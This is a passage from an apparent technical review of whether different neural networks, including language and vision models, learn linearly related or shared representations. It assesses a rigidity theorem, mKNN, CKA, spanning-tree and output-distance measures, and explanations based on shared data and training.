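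Nelson and colleagues call this difficulty the main limitation of their work. They cite evidence that weight decay, normalization and residual connections push singular values toward 1, which would keep L small. But even if every singular value were within 1 percent of 1, the bound in three dimensions would be 2.7 times the diameter.

Language models raise two further problems. First, a model with a limited context length has only finitely many possible inputs, so its hidden vectors are isolated points and cannot form a convex set. Second, Nelson and colleagues apply their theorem to language models by treating the final embedding as the output r(h(x)). The proof requires the two models' outputs to be equal, but equal predictions determine that embedding only up to an invertible linear map.

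This matters, for example, when the hidden layer is the final embedding itself, so that r does nothing and L is 0. The theorem would then imply that linearly equivalent models always differ by a rigid map. The two-dimensional models at the start of this report are a counterexample, since the matrix between them doubles one coordinate and halves the other. Using the centered logits as the output would repair the argument, because models with equal predictions have equal centered logits. But L would then have to cover the final linear layer too, so the unembeddings would have to stretch all directions almost equally.

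The theorem gives a reason why hidden layers in large language models might be related by a nearly rigid map, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how closely such a map would fit.

### Nearest neighbors across architectures

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some process images and others text. According to Gröger and colleagues, the evidence for this came from both global measures such as CKA and local measures based on nearest neighbors. The two kinds of measure gave different results only after Gröger and colleagues corrected them for chance.

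The main local measure is mutual k-nearest neighbors (mKNN). For each input, it finds the k closest other inputs in each model and computes the fraction that the two lists share. The score is this fraction averaged over all inputs. For unrelated models, the expected score on n inputs is k/(n − 1), whatever the models' widths. With 10 neighbors and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

The mKNN score measures how often inputs have the same nearest neighbors in two models, not whether the models' representations are linearly related. Suppose one model places three inputs at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the second input is nearest to the first. Tripling the first coordinate is a linear map, but it moves the second input to (3, 0), which leaves the third nearest to the first. Conversely, bending a line of points into a gentle arc keeps each point's nearest neighbors the same, but no linear map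 turns the line into the arc.

Gröger and colleagues compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, using 1,024 images and their captions. For each of the 204 pairs, they reported the highest similarity between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two effects inflate the scores of larger models. Wider representations have more chance similarity. By the approximation given earlier, two unrelated 4,096-dimensional representations with equal variance in every direction would have a CKA of 0.80 on 1,024 inputs. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the maximum is higher by chance alone.

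To correct for both, they applied the shuffled baseline described earlier to this maximum, using the same shuffle at every layer. The table gives the correlation between each similarity score and the language models' ranking by capability.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

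Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on shared local neighborhoods but not on a shared global geometry. The global trend has weakened considerably, though correlations of about 0.4 remain.

None of this bears on linear identifiability. The vision models do not predict words, so the two models in a pair have no common set of labels. Some representations also have more dimensions than there are inputs, up to eight times as many, so a linear map could fit the sample perfectly even if the models were unrelated.

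### Neighbors or distances?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing mKNN with CKA mixes up two questions. mKNN is local and ignores the sizes of distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so their results could differ for either reason.

They therefore added a global measure that ignores the sizes of distances. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. Their score is the fraction of links that two models' trees share. On the same 204 pairs, this score also rose with model size after correction, and its rank correlation with mKNN was 0.968.

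Some of that correlation follows from how the new score is defined. The link from an input to its nearest neighbor always belongs to the minimum spanning tree, so more than half of the tree's links are nearest-neighbor links, which makes the score partly local.

You et al. then required the models to agree on distances as well. They multiplied each shared link by a weight that is 1 if, after a common rescaling, the link has the same length in both models, and that falls as the lengths diverge. A parameter τ sets how quickly the weight falls. The table shows how much of the original score remained, along with the weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10 percent.

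| τ | Weight at a 10 percent difference | mKNN remaining | Spanning tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The decline is almost the same for both scores, which supports the claim that distances matter more than the choice between local and global. But the last row requires agreement to within about 1 percent. The first two rows would be consistent with typical differences of 10 to 20 percent, which is fairly close for an image model and a language model. You and colleagues recognize that stricter weights must lower the score, and they put more emphasis on the finding that the rise in similarity with model size also flattened as τ decreased.

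### Comparing models through their outputs

Two papers from autumn 2026 avoid hidden coordinates by comparing what the models compute. Picozzi measures the distance between two contexts i and j by the difference between the model's next-token distributions,

d = 2 arccos Σ √(pᵢ(a) pⱼ(a)), with the sum running over all tokens a.

This is the Fisher–Rao distance. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the distance between inputs a and b is 0.55 in both models, although the angle between their embeddings differs greatly from one model to the other. Picozzi compares only how models rank pairs of contexts by this distance, so the models don't need to share a vocabulary.

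These rankings had an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.61 for distances between last-layer vectors. The figure for the middle layers was 0.62, so the correlation was no higher for the last layer.

The high output correlation does not mean that the models make nearly equal predictions. For pairs with the same tokenizer, Picozzi measured the distance between the square roots of the two models' probabilities in each context, which is 0 for equal predictions and 1.41 for predictions with no token in common. The median ranged from 0.30 to 0.71, yet the rankings correlated at 0.76 to 0.83. Models can agree on which contexts resemble each other while assigning substantially different probabilities to the next token, so a high ranking correlation doesn't establish the theorem's premise.

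A small distance between square-root probabilities would not be enough either. The square of this distance never exceeds the KL divergence, so the distance is small whenever the KL divergence is, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small KL divergence does not guarantee a nearly linear relation between embeddings. The logit distance is stricter because it is also sensitive to differences between very small probabilities.

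*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* does use logits. It ranks input tokens by how much they matter to a model. Each token's score is the average attention it receives from later positions, weighted by the size of what each attention head passes on and summed over the heads. Across 67 language models with 0.27 to 117 billion parameters, one model's token ranking had an average correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the others on the same document, and 0.02 with the consensus on a different document.

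A related score, the marginal influence, measures how strongly the logits respond to small changes in each input token. The paper proves that two models have similar marginal influence if their logits are close and both models are sufficiently smooth. The logits must be close for slightly altered inputs as well as for the original text, because the score depends on derivatives.

Model pairs with closer logits agreed more on influence and attention. This trend held within each group of models that share a tokenizer, across 26 pairs and 100 documents.

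The observations are not independent, because the 15 Pythia pairs are all the pairs that six models can form, and the 10 Qwen pairs are all those that five can form. Models of similar size probably have both closer logits and more similar internal workings, so the closer logits may not cause the similarity. The scores also show only that models rely on the same input tokens, which two models could do even if no linear map relates their hidden vectors.

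### Data, training and dominant directions

Shared data is the simplest explanation for agreement between very different models. Picozzi tested it with eight pairs of artificial languages. The languages in each pair had the same token frequencies and the same overall unpredictability but different rules for which token follows which context. Networks of three architectures learned each language. Changing the language changed the distances between outputs almost exactly as the rules implied, while changing the architecture made little difference.

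That result is convincing for outputs, but it was close to inevitable because the networks predicted accurately, so their output distributions had to resemble those of the language. It doesn't show that the data determines hidden representations. Picozzi's comparison of language models with a vision model trained without text is more relevant to that question. The distances between concepts in the two kinds of model had a rank correlation of 0.39, and 84 percent of this association remained after controlling for how often the words occur together in text. Some similarity between hidden vectors therefore seems to reflect the things that images and words both describe.

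Training could also produce agreement by favoring some solutions over others. If weight decay and residual connections do keep distortion low, they would push hidden layers toward a rigid relation. This might help explain why a rotation did almost as well as a general linear map between the two Pythia models with different seeds. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, agreement between model families stayed near zero early in training, until the models predicted better than a simple table of word pairs, then rose as their loss fell. But shared data would explain this timing just as well, since models have to learn the data's statistics before they can agree on them.

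A third possibility is that the models share only a few dominant directions, which can be enough for a CKA close to 1. Picozzi compared how the final-layer directions that most affect each model's predictions change token probabilities. Much of the overlap between model families arose only because the same tokens tend to have large probability changes in every model. Correcting for this left about 9 percent of the overlap, mostly in the leading directions.

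Seed pairs could help separate these explanations. One can check for dominant directions by removing the leading principal components from both hidden layers and recomputing the canonical correlations on held-out inputs. If the score drops sharply, a few directions were responsible for most of it. One can study the effect of training with the PolyPythias runs that vary only the initial weights or only the data order. If hidden layers agree much better when the initial weights are the same, shared data cannot fully explain the similarity.
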